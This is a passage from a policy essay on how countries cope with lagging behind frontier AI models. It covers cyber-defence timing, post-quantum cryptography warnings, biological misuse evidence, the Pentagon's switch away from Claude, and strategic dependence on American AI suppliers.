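Much of the useful preparation needs no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to reduce the harm from a capability once it has spread to a given extent, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. A hospital might disconnect a scanner from the internet, install security fixes faster, and practise working from paper records and backups.

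The case for giving defenders access first is that their work takes longer. If both sides get a model on the same day, an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find and fix as many as possible. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* describes Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme as attempts to give defenders that head start.

Giving only some defenders early access leaves the others less informed. An anonymous security researcher said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that he uses frontier models to see how attack skills are developing, and that restrictions could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what is coming. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI won't strengthen defenders unless governments and companies deliberately spread it among them. These are good reasons to give more defenders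 early access and more help, but they don't justify giving attackers access at the same time.

The buffer may also be shorter than the lag between models. Toner concedes that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Japan's Sakana AI claims to reach the level of Mythos by switching between publicly available models. Sakana is judging its own product, but if such combinations work well, holding back a single model gains less time than one would expect from its test scores.

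### What happens when both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They measure the balance by how much an attacker must invest relative to the defender to reach a given level of success, or by how well the attacker does when that ratio stays fixed. In their models of ground invasions and of undiscovered software flaws, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so building the second half adds far more protection than building the first.

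A simple example, which is not their own model, shows how this works for software. A program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, which on average number

100 × p × (1 − p)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
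| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

When both sides go from finding 10 per cent of flaws to finding 50 per cent, the attacker's stock of usable flaws nearly triples. It returns to its original level only when both find 90 per cent. Even when both find 99 per cent, the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of holding at least one usable flaw, which may be all it needs.

A gap between the two models changes the result a great deal. If the defender finds 90 per cent of the flaws and the attacker finds 50 per cent, the attacker finds 5 per cent that the defender misses. If they swap models, that share rises to 45 per cent.

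The example is too pessimistic because it treats the searches as independent. Similar models tend to find the same flaws, so fewer are left for the attacker alone to find. The example also assumes the program never changes, which is too optimistic because every new version brings new flaws. Nobody knows where real software falls in this table, but companies with Mythos were still disclosing far more flaws in September 2026 than before, so earlier searches had clearly missed a lot. When searches miss a lot, equal progress on both sides may well help attackers, which strengthens the case for letting defenders start first.

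### Calculating the protection time

Early access protects an organisation from a flaw only once someone has found the flaw, repaired it and installed the fix. If attackers get the same capability after a certain lag,

protection time = lag − (time to find + time to repair + time to install)

A negative result means that attackers can find the flaw before the organisation has closed it.

The lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks is 120 to 210 days. Thirty days is a fair allowance for finding flaws, since Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious ones in about a month. The repair times in the table are 22 days for a fast vendor, which is Mosk's median from registering a flaw to publishing it, and the customary 90 days for a slow one. The installation time of one day is what Linux distributors typically need to ship a fix, and 60 days is about how long the fix had been out when the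 2017 attack hit English hospitals. The 180 days for a ministry is an assumption for an organisation that updates its systems twice a year.

| Organisation | Find | Repair | Install | Total, in days | With a 120-day lag | With a 210-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server that installs fixes at once | 30 | 22 | 1 | 53 | Protected for 67 days | Protected for 157 |
| Hospital, fast vendor | 30 | 22 | 60 | 112 | Protected for 8 | Protected for 98 |
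| Hospital, slow vendor | 30 | 90 | 60 | 180 | Exposed for 60 | Protected for 30 |
| Ministry, fast vendor | 30 | 22 | 180 | 232 | Exposed for 112 | Exposed for 22 |
| Ministry, slow vendor | 30 | 90 | 180 | 300 | Exposed for 180 | Exposed for 90 |

Each organisation's total is also the shortest lag that would protect it. The hospital with a slow vendor needs six months. The ministry needs nearly eight months with a fast vendor and about ten with a slow one. Ten months is longer than even the nine-month forecast for Chinese models.

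Software that only its owner searches for flaws, such as a bank's own payment system, gets its protection later. Glasswing's second group started about eight weeks after the first, so its members lose that time. An organisation that never gets early access can use only the models that attackers can also use, so its lag is zero and its protection time for the hardest flaws is negative however fast it works.

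These figures overstate the danger because attackers also need time to search, and they never exploit most published flaws. But half of all repairs take longer than the median. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a weak model may be able to exploit a flaw it could never have found. The lag still gives some protection on hard targets like the Chrome browser, where Kimi K3 failed, but a hospital using software that is easier to attack may be in danger from the day the fix appears.

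Cutting a day from installation helps at least as much as adding a day to the lag, and an organisation can usually do more about its installation time. A ministry that cuts that time from 180 days to 60 gains four months, which equals AISI's lower estimate of the lag.

### The Five Eyes warning and attacks so far

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (22 June 2026) that frontier models would transform both attack and defence sooner than industry expected: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies acknowledge that their advice isn't new. They want leaders to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online, install fixes faster, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for the break-ins that will still happen. They also call systems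 that no longer get updates strategic liabilities. No lag is long enough to protect such a system, because a fix will never arrive, so its owner has to replace or isolate it.

CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking models to be broadly available to the public within a year. The published statement makes a weaker claim and gives no evidence for its timetable. Officials told Axios that the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency.

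AISI's range implied that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and early November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, none had by late November, so this buffer seems to have lasted longer than the measured average, though perhaps not by much.

There is little public evidence of real attacks with open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that relied on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, and linked it with moderate confidence to a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. Most other known cases involve closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram,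 the Nigerian militant group, mostly uses closed AI to plan attacks.

That imbalance doesn't mean open models are safer. Anthropic could report the Claude attacks because it could see them, but developers of open models can't see what attackers do with them on private servers. Attackers also have less reason to use open models while closed ones still help them, which may change as developers of closed models tighten their safeguards. CyberScoop claims older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what alarmed the US government about Fable 5 in June.

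States may have better models than the published ones. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that China may well have very good models it keeps to itself. Against a state with such models, defenders have less time than the lag of open-weight models suggests.

### Encryption that takes years to replace

Some repairs take longer than attackers are likely to lag behind the frontier. Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on today's computers. A large quantum computer would break the two most common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, though nobody has built one yet. The US standards institute, NIST, has therefore published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography.

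On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber security agency CISA and the White House's cyber director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. In their joint statement, they said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA sounded more worried in a separate notice, where it told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new methods immediately. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, soon endorsed the advice, but none of them identified the weakness or the systems it affects.

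Many people connected the warning with papers Anthropic had published two days earlier on the lattice mathematics behind two of the new standards, but a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the company's new method beats earlier ones only on quantum computers and only for keys far longer than anyone uses, but it lowers Anthropic's long-term confidence in the type of lattice that both standards use.

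Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that people should treat anything using RSA or elliptic curves as affected. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi replied, in Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, that nothing in the official warnings shows that the common curves are broken. Prince's advice is a sensible planning assumption, but so far the public has only his word and the agencies' that the threat exists.

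An executive order from June gives American agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most valuable systems, until 2031 to protect digital signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) also announced a pilot project, which is not due to finish until the end of 2027. The first deadline is at least three years after December 2026. If the discovery led to a practical attack and rivals reproduced it in nine months, even the most valuable systems could be exposed for more than two years.

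The new encryption methods come too late for data that somebody has already stolen. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. If a ministry uses the old encryption until 2030 to send records that must stay secret for ten years, those records are at risk until 2040. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that thieves could steal a code-breaking discovery from the laboratory that made it, in which case attackers would not lag behind at all.

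Those who learn of such a discovery late mostly miss out on information. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reports that Cloudflare, which knew about the discovery while it was still secret, has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. A foreign bank that wasn't briefed doesn't know which systems to replace first, but it can protect itself without a frontier model because the new standards are public. It can list where it uses RSA and elliptic curves, ask its suppliers when they will upgrade, and start with the data that must stay secret longest. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that can't be upgraded yet.

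The new encryption methods may also need replacing. In WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Andrew Rogoyski says that AI may reveal further weaknesses in future encryption, or better ways to protect it. It is therefore probably worth paying extra for equipment that lets its owner change the encryption method again.

According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the three agencies expect criminals and America's adversaries to get these capabilities too, and want to strengthen systems before that happens. Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that discoveries like this could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. The lead at least let the companies warn the US government first, but everyone else depends on what the companies and the government choose to share.

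### Biological misuse

In biology, defenders need months or years to develop a vaccine or build a network for detecting disease. Attackers are also delayed, because they have to do laboratory work, and a model can only advise them on it.

The best evidence on how much that advice helps comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Four of those with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent). A rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of AI runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate. But the result makes it very unlikely that those models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

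The trial is a poor guide to the frontier models of late 2026, and no comparable trial of newer models seems to exist. It may be a better guide to open-weight models, since Kimi K2.6 scores about the same on Epoch's general index as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. But that index doesn't measure how well a model can help someone through an experiment.

Developers set thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, and they distinguish between helping novices make known biological weapons and helping experts make new ones. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its Deep Research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known threats. Toner quoted this and concluded that the adaptation buffer for that ability had already begun. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted stricter biological safeguards in mid-2025 as a precaution. Anthropic said in its June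 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

Those thresholds are the companies' own judgements, which outsiders can't easily check. They also do little about open-weight models. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that nobody can police a powerful model that people run on their own hardware. That is right, but it doesn't show how much help these models give attackers. AISI's cyber results can't show this either, since AISI warns against applying them to other fields. There is no good public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in biology.

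Governments can start preparing without that estimate. Toner, who stresses that she isn't an expert in biosecurity, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks sooner. Most of these measures would also help against natural epidemics, so they could be worth their cost even if AI gives attackers little help.

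## Judging the effect on military and bargaining power

Second-best AI gives governments two worries that most firms don't have. They may have to fight an enemy with better models, and they may have to give in to demands from the supplier of their own. In 2026 the US military lost a model it preferred when it had to give up Claude in the middle of a war.

### Military tasks that need the best model

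Much of the work in armed forces is office work, such as writing orders, planning convoys and tracking spare parts. These are mostly threshold tasks, because a better convoy plan adds nothing if the fuel already arrives on time. If staff officers are affected like the consultants in Merali's experiment, using a model six months out of date adds about 4 per cent to the time this work takes.

It is harder to judge how much a weaker model matters in intelligence analysis. The Pentagon's main platform for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays a BBC report, says that analysts use Maven to search satellite images and drone footage, and that language models then help them pick out possible targets and write one-page briefs for their superiors. Armies collect far more material than people can examine, so a model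 that costs a quarter as much may find more than a better one, because it can read four times as much for the same money. The better model is worth having when the enemy tries to fool the analysts by hiding its launchers well or setting out decoys. Errors are also more serious than in an office, since a strike on a false target can't be undone.

Drones and other autonomous weapons can't use the best language models directly. Jamming cuts their link to a data centre, so they have to run a model on board, and models the size of Kimi K3 are far too big for that. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a researcher at the US Army's cyber institute, makes this point in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He estimates that frontier capabilities take up to a year to reach consumer hardware. A side with the best large model can still distil better small ones from it, or have it write the software for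 its drones. But batteries, explosives and the number of drones a country can build probably matter more than these advantages.

Cyber operations depend most on having the best model, as the test of Kimi K3 against the Chrome browser suggests. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a government test Claude Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours, and that American agencies have tried it for espionage as well as defence. Leicht mentions early reports that the National Security Agency may already have used Mythos in attacks. He also describes an executive order that gives the US government exclusive use of new frontier models for up to 30 days before they are released publicly. That is enough time to break into a network and leave a way back in, though not to reorganise an army.

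Weapons research falls between these cases. A better model may suggest a better material or missile design, but someone still has to test it and build a factory for it. Leicht told Reed that if a product takes 24 months to come off the production line, a few months' lead in inventing it hardly matters. He expects such a lead to matter more as factories become more automated and designers can test each version faster.

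### Who can turn a model into military strength

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that adopting a new way of fighting takes money and organisational capital, which is roughly an armed force's ability to change how it works. A force has more of this capital if it spends on experiments, defines its main purpose broadly and hasn't had too many decades to settle into its habits. In his theory, an expensive innovation that needs little reorganisation favours rich states, but one that needs a lot can leave an old power behind, even the power that invented it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers but used them mainly to support its battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to make carriers their main striking force.

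In a 2018 essay on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine, a technology with many uses, most of them civilian. He expected AI to spread fast and give its first user only a short advantage if companies lead its development. He expected purely military AI to spread more slowly.

Like the Knight First Amendment Institute, Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials. AI researchers publish their methods, others copy them within months, and the chips are for sale, so no country can keep an AI breakthrough to itself for long. The advantage goes to whoever has the chips, the engineers who can fit a model to a military problem, and the quickest procedures. The Pentagon has accordingly ordered its staff to start using commercial models within thirty days of release. But officers who go through the US Army's AI training scheme get promoted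 less often than their peers, and Dotterrer thinks China's institutions are better designed to move civilian technology into its forces.

Dotterrer's case is weakest on the speed of copying. He says open-weight models lag by three months, which is at the low end of the published estimates. More than seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, no open-weight model had matched it. Restricted models evidently spread more slowly than published ideas. His other claim, that procedures decide who benefits, has better support, much of it from his employer's experience.

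### When the Pentagon lost Claude

At the start of 2026 the US military depended on one supplier, Anthropic, for its most sensitive AI work. *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* (Manson and Eastland) reports that until shortly before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its AI system was the only one that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude, Anthropic's model, in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro.

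The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, the department formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The US military kept using Claude against Iran, and Manson and Eastland's sources called it central to American operations.

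That description may exaggerate what Claude did. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, compares Claude to a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to any weapon. A source close to Palantir told the magazine that putting a different model on a classified network was simple, but everything people had built around Claude was harder to replace.

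Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story from March, describes the losses from dropping Claude. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, and others were about to lose agents they had made to sift data. Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, so it had to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn worried that operators who had learned where Claude goes wrong would keep checking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones.

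The Pentagon quickly found substitutes for Claude. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, though after a public outcry it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. xAI had just agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems. However, ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports doubts that Grok was an equal replacement, and a contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Google also signed a contract.

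By 10 September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven had switched months earlier, and that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reprints a claim by the BBC's sources that the military was still using Claude, including in operations against Iran, a week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped. The announcement came at least a month after the deadline. Michael had reason to play down the difficulties, and the sources, some of them AI contractors, may have had reasons to exaggerate them. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A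 Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities". That wording leaves some doubt about whether all use has ended.

There seems to be no public report of an operation that failed or slowed down because of the change. The closest thing to a measurement is one official's estimate, quoted by Vincent, that 20 minutes with Claude at home gets as much done as four hours on government systems. That is a twelvefold difference, far more than Merali's participants gained from a newer model. But the official blamed the government's set-up, which did not allow agents or give the model access to email, not the model.

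The Pentagon replaced one leading American supplier with three others, so its experience is weak evidence of how much a military loses by fighting with a model six months behind. But it shows that losing a familiar tool can cause months of trouble even when good substitutes are available. Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms manufacturer, expected little disruption because no part of its work depended on a single supplier's model, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Michael has since said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute.

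### How long a lead must be to decide a war

A lead becomes decisive if the side that has it can use it to do something that its rival can't reverse by catching up. That takes time, because a new capability has no military effect until the forces can use it. If both sides eventually make the same discovery, the leader has the resulting weapon to itself for

exclusive period = lead + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

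The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. If it took that long to adopt each new model, a rival whose models were six months behind but took only one month to adopt would be using equally good ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Pentagon, because changing suppliers is harder than installing an update, but it shows how easily slow procedures can cancel out a lead.

For physical weapons, production matters too. Suppose both sides take 24 months to get a new missile into production, and the leader invented it six months earlier. If the leader builds 100 a month, it has 600 when its rival's first one appears. A rival that builds 200 a month catches up six months later. In cyber operations, where fielding can take days, the leader keeps nearly all of its six-month lead.

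In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, discuss the possibility that very advanced AI might suddenly give whoever leads a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back. They want the US government to prepare for this without assuming it will happen. They say technical breakthroughs have rarely been decisive by themselves, with nuclear weapons the main exception. Like Horowitz, they also say that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it first.

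A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson starts from the possibility that AI and robots will make growth accelerate, because a larger economy can build more of the machines that do its research and work. The larger economy would then pull away. A follower on the same path but six months behind would be smaller by a factor of 2^(6/D), where D is the leader's doubling time in months.

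| Time for the leader's economy to double | Leader's advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

A country that now produces a quarter of the world's output would have to triple its output relative to the rest of the world to match everyone else combined. A six-month lead would be enough only once its economy was doubling about every four months. China's economy, at its fastest, took six or seven years to double. Davidson's argument is consistent, but it depends on factories, mines and power stations growing far faster than they ever have. It also assumes that the leader stays ahead throughout, although everyone else would have strong reasons to copy its machines, buy them or steal the designs.

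Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to turning such a lead into control over a rival. A state that can still destroy several cities after losing a war can refuse to surrender. Suppose 200 of its warheads survive a first strike, and the leader's new defences have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the interceptions are independent, the chance of stopping all 200 is only about 13 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the defences would need to stop each warhead about 99.95 per cent of the time, and the leader could never test them against a real attack beforehand. A cyberattack that disabled the rival's command system would avoid this problem, but a military that fears one can keep that system simple and disconnected from other networks.

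The rival may also try to sabotage the leader or steal its model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any project that looks close to giving one country dominance. If spies steal the leading model's weights, the lead ends as soon as the rival has enough chips to run it. Such theft would be most attractive when the gap was largest.

With the models of late 2026, a lead of a few months could well decide a particular cyber operation, but it is hard to see how it could decide a war between nuclear powers. A state without nuclear weapons has fewer ways to resist. If AI cut the time needed to turn an idea into a working weapon from years to weeks, the same lead would be much more dangerous.

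### Access as a weapon

Even in peacetime, a supplier can use its customers' dependence to get what it wants. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to develop hubs, because newcomers join wherever most others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the United States obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman add that a hub on its territory gives a government little power unless it also has suitable laws and agencies at home.

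Hosted AI models fit this description well. The leading developers are American, and the US government showed that it has the legal means to cut off access when its June directive removed Fable 5 from every customer in one evening. The panopticon effect is also possible, because customers send their documents and code to the developer's servers. Mistral's chief executive objected to letting Mythos scan the French army's software for this reason.

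But the chokepoint is weaker than SWIFT's in one respect. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses its easiest connection to thousands of other banks, and no small rival network can replace it. If a country loses access to Claude, it can still run Kimi on its own machines, so it loses only the difference in capability between the two. Apart from the money and effort needed to switch, the power to cut off access is therefore only as strong as the capability gap, and it is greater for contest tasks than for threshold tasks.

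NATO members faced this problem in July, when their leaders met in Ankara. The US government was deciding which allies could use the most cyber-capable models, while European governments were asking for access and developing their own defence AI. Stanciuc still expected the official programme to barely mention the subject. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies can get every capability that adversaries can if they move first, but most allies couldn't get Mythos no matter how fast they moved.

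Formal partnership hasn't guaranteed access either. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and others. It covers cooperation in areas from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. The declaration is political, so it gives its signatories no enforceable right to use a model. The June directive made no exception for their citizens.

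Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, says in Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* that Washington should not have withheld Mythos from its Five Eyes partners, because the United States relies on them too. She thinks the administration may change course now that Democrats have won a majority in Congress. Priority access would help Australia and Britain, but a later administration could withdraw it, as Britain's safety institute found when it lost access to unreleased models in the autumn.

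The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows the same kind of dependence from the other side. The Pentagon complained that a vendor was trying to "insert itself into the chain of command". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September, a month after a judge in California had ruled for the company in a related case. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was installed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full court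 to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

That reasoning applies more strongly to other countries. If the US government considers an American company too risky a supplier, even though the company is subject to American law, a foreign defence ministry has at least as much reason to worry, because it depends on both the company and the government that regulates it.

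### Richer but unable to refuse

Leicht thinks such dependence could become permanent. His argument in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* assumes that AI keeps improving, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that power goes to whoever uses the best AI most effectively. Americans would still have some protection, because their government can tax and regulate the developers, but other countries would have none. Those countries would grow richer and healthier by today's standards, but so much more slowly than the leaders that they would have little to offer the leaders and little power to resist them.

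A country can lose bargaining power while getting richer, as an invented example shows. Suppose its annual income is $1,020 billion with frontier AI and would be $1,015 billion with the best model nobody can withdraw. If its supplier threatens to cut off frontier access unless it meets a demand, refusing would cost it $5 billion a year. Twenty years later, its income is $3,000 billion with frontier AI and would be $2,000 billion with the best model nobody can withdraw. Even if it refused, it would be nearly twice as rich as before, but it would lose a third of its income, and few governments could accept that loss and stay in office.

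The example depends on the gap growing. If the freely available model gave the country $2,950 billion in the later year, the country could refuse nearly as easily as before. Leicht's conclusion therefore holds only if fast followers fail or contest tasks become a much larger part of the economy, and there is still little evidence for either. Reed also objected that the United States is already stronger than most countries in most ways, yet they do reasonably well. France and Germany refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003 even though they were less powerful than the United States. Leicht replied that a lead in AI could compound in a way that earlier advantages did not.

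Middle powers can also threaten to withhold supplies that American AI needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean firms make much of the fast memory those chips need, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. A complete halt in any of these supplies would eventually do more harm to American AI than losing Fable did to Europe. But the harm would come slowly, because a factory that can't buy new machines can keep using the ones it has until they need parts, while cutting off a hosted model takes effect at once. A halt would also hurt the country that imposed it. Washington could retaliate directly against ASML, whose most advanced machines need a light source that its American subsidiary makes in San Diego.

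Withholding market access is a weaker threat. Losing European customers would cost the American developers money, and they might then lobby Washington on Europe's behalf. But European firms would have to use weaker models, and Leicht fears that governments would then have to protect those firms from foreign competitors as well. Each new barrier would increase the need for another and make it more painful to reopen the market. He notes that South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries successfully for a time, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, unlike today's middle powers.

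Energy and land for data centres look more promising, because American developers are short of both. Leicht argues that the United States would hesitate to break an agreement with a host country if doing so meant losing computing power it had already paid for. Anthropic wants to train models in Australia, which gives Canberra something to bargain with, though the company is considering several countries. A host that can cut off a data centre's electricity still can't run the model without the help of the model's owner.

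Skilled manufacturing may give countries that are good at it, such as Germany, Italy and Japan, their longest-lasting leverage, because someone has to make the robots, drones and medicines that AI designs. Leicht told Reed that the United States would still have more leverage and an incentive to rebuild such industries at home. It could also respond to a dispute over AI by imposing tariffs or by sharing less intelligence with European governments that need it because of the war in Ukraine. A country's ability to hold out in such a dispute may therefore depend largely on how much it relies on American protection.

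What a country should offer also depends on what Washington and Beijing want from AI. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) describes three possibilities. If both treat AI mainly as a weapon, they will share it only with useful partners who can keep secrets. If both treat it as a product, like oil, anyone with enough money can buy it. The third possibility is that the United States guards its models to preserve a lead of about six months, while China gives its own away to win customers and allies. This third possibility was a good prediction of much of 2026, though American companies still sell most of their models to nearly everyone.

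The third situation may force middle powers to choose a side, but it also gives them another source of AI models. Each time Washington cuts allies off, Chinese open-weight models look safer, even to governments that distrust China. Farrell and Newman expected states that fear a chokepoint to try to build a way round it. The Pentagon reacted this way to Anthropic's restrictions. Allies that lost Fable altogether have at least as much reason to look for alternatives, but most models of comparable quality are also American.

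## Choosing how to live with a gap

A country that can't find an equal substitute for American models can still limit the harm from losing them. Protection costs money and usually reduces performance somewhat, so it helps to know which kind of loss to prepare for.

### Overcharged, rationed or cut off

Leicht describes three supply risks and warns that a remedy for one may be useless or far too expensive for another. In the mildest case, developers overcharge by raising prices or by no longer offering the full version of a model on the old terms. Developers can't easily overcharge customers who can easily leave, so Leicht advises countries to own the software around the model, such as its instructions and its connections to databases, and to make that software work with any supplier's model. Leicht also advises them to avoid data centre deals that tie a building to one developer.

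A developer may also ration access, for example because it needs its chips to train its next model or to serve customers at home. Leicht compares this to oil exporters holding back supply, but a country can't stockpile answers to questions nobody has asked yet the way it can stockpile oil. A contract gives limited protection, since the supplier can always claim a technical shortage. Buying from data centres in several places, such as the Gulf and Norway, makes it less likely that one shortage affects a country's whole supply. Having enough computing power at home gives more protection, but it also costs more.

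The worst case is a complete cut-off. Before the June shutdown, Leicht called this a nuclear option because it would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time. He doubts that anyone can escape the risk entirely, since a country that ran its whole economy on its own models and chips would run out of money before the emergency came. He would protect the uses that matter for national security by building secure data centres at home and signing contracts that let a developer's models run there. He would also keep a weaker allied developer, such as Mistral, as a shared fallback.

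The table compares the main remedies. The costs of domestic hardware and specialised models are rough estimates by Woodward and Rogoyski, and the cost of a pooled laboratory comes from Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026). The other entries are judgements.

| Remedy | Cost | Supply risks it answers | Other limits it eases | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for frontier access | Usage fees and political concessions | Overcharging, some rationing | Late access, withheld functions | The supplier's government overrides it |
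| Several suppliers | Extra testing and integration | Overcharging, rationing | Functions that one supplier withholds | One government cuts off all of them |
| Open-weight model on domestic hardware | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | All three, at lower quality | Withheld functions | Too little hardware, or no new releases |
| National fast follower | Billions of dollars | All three, at lower quality | Few | It falls behind, and the government forces people to use it |
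| Pooled frontier laboratory | About $500 billion over four years | All three | All, if it succeeds | A member leaves, or Washington stops the chips |
| Specialised model | Under $10 million each | All three, for one kind of task | A weak or restricted general model | A newer general model overtakes it |
| Faster adoption and ordinary security work | Hundreds of millions of dollars | None | The harm from a weaker model | Results take years |

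### Contracts and the governments behind them

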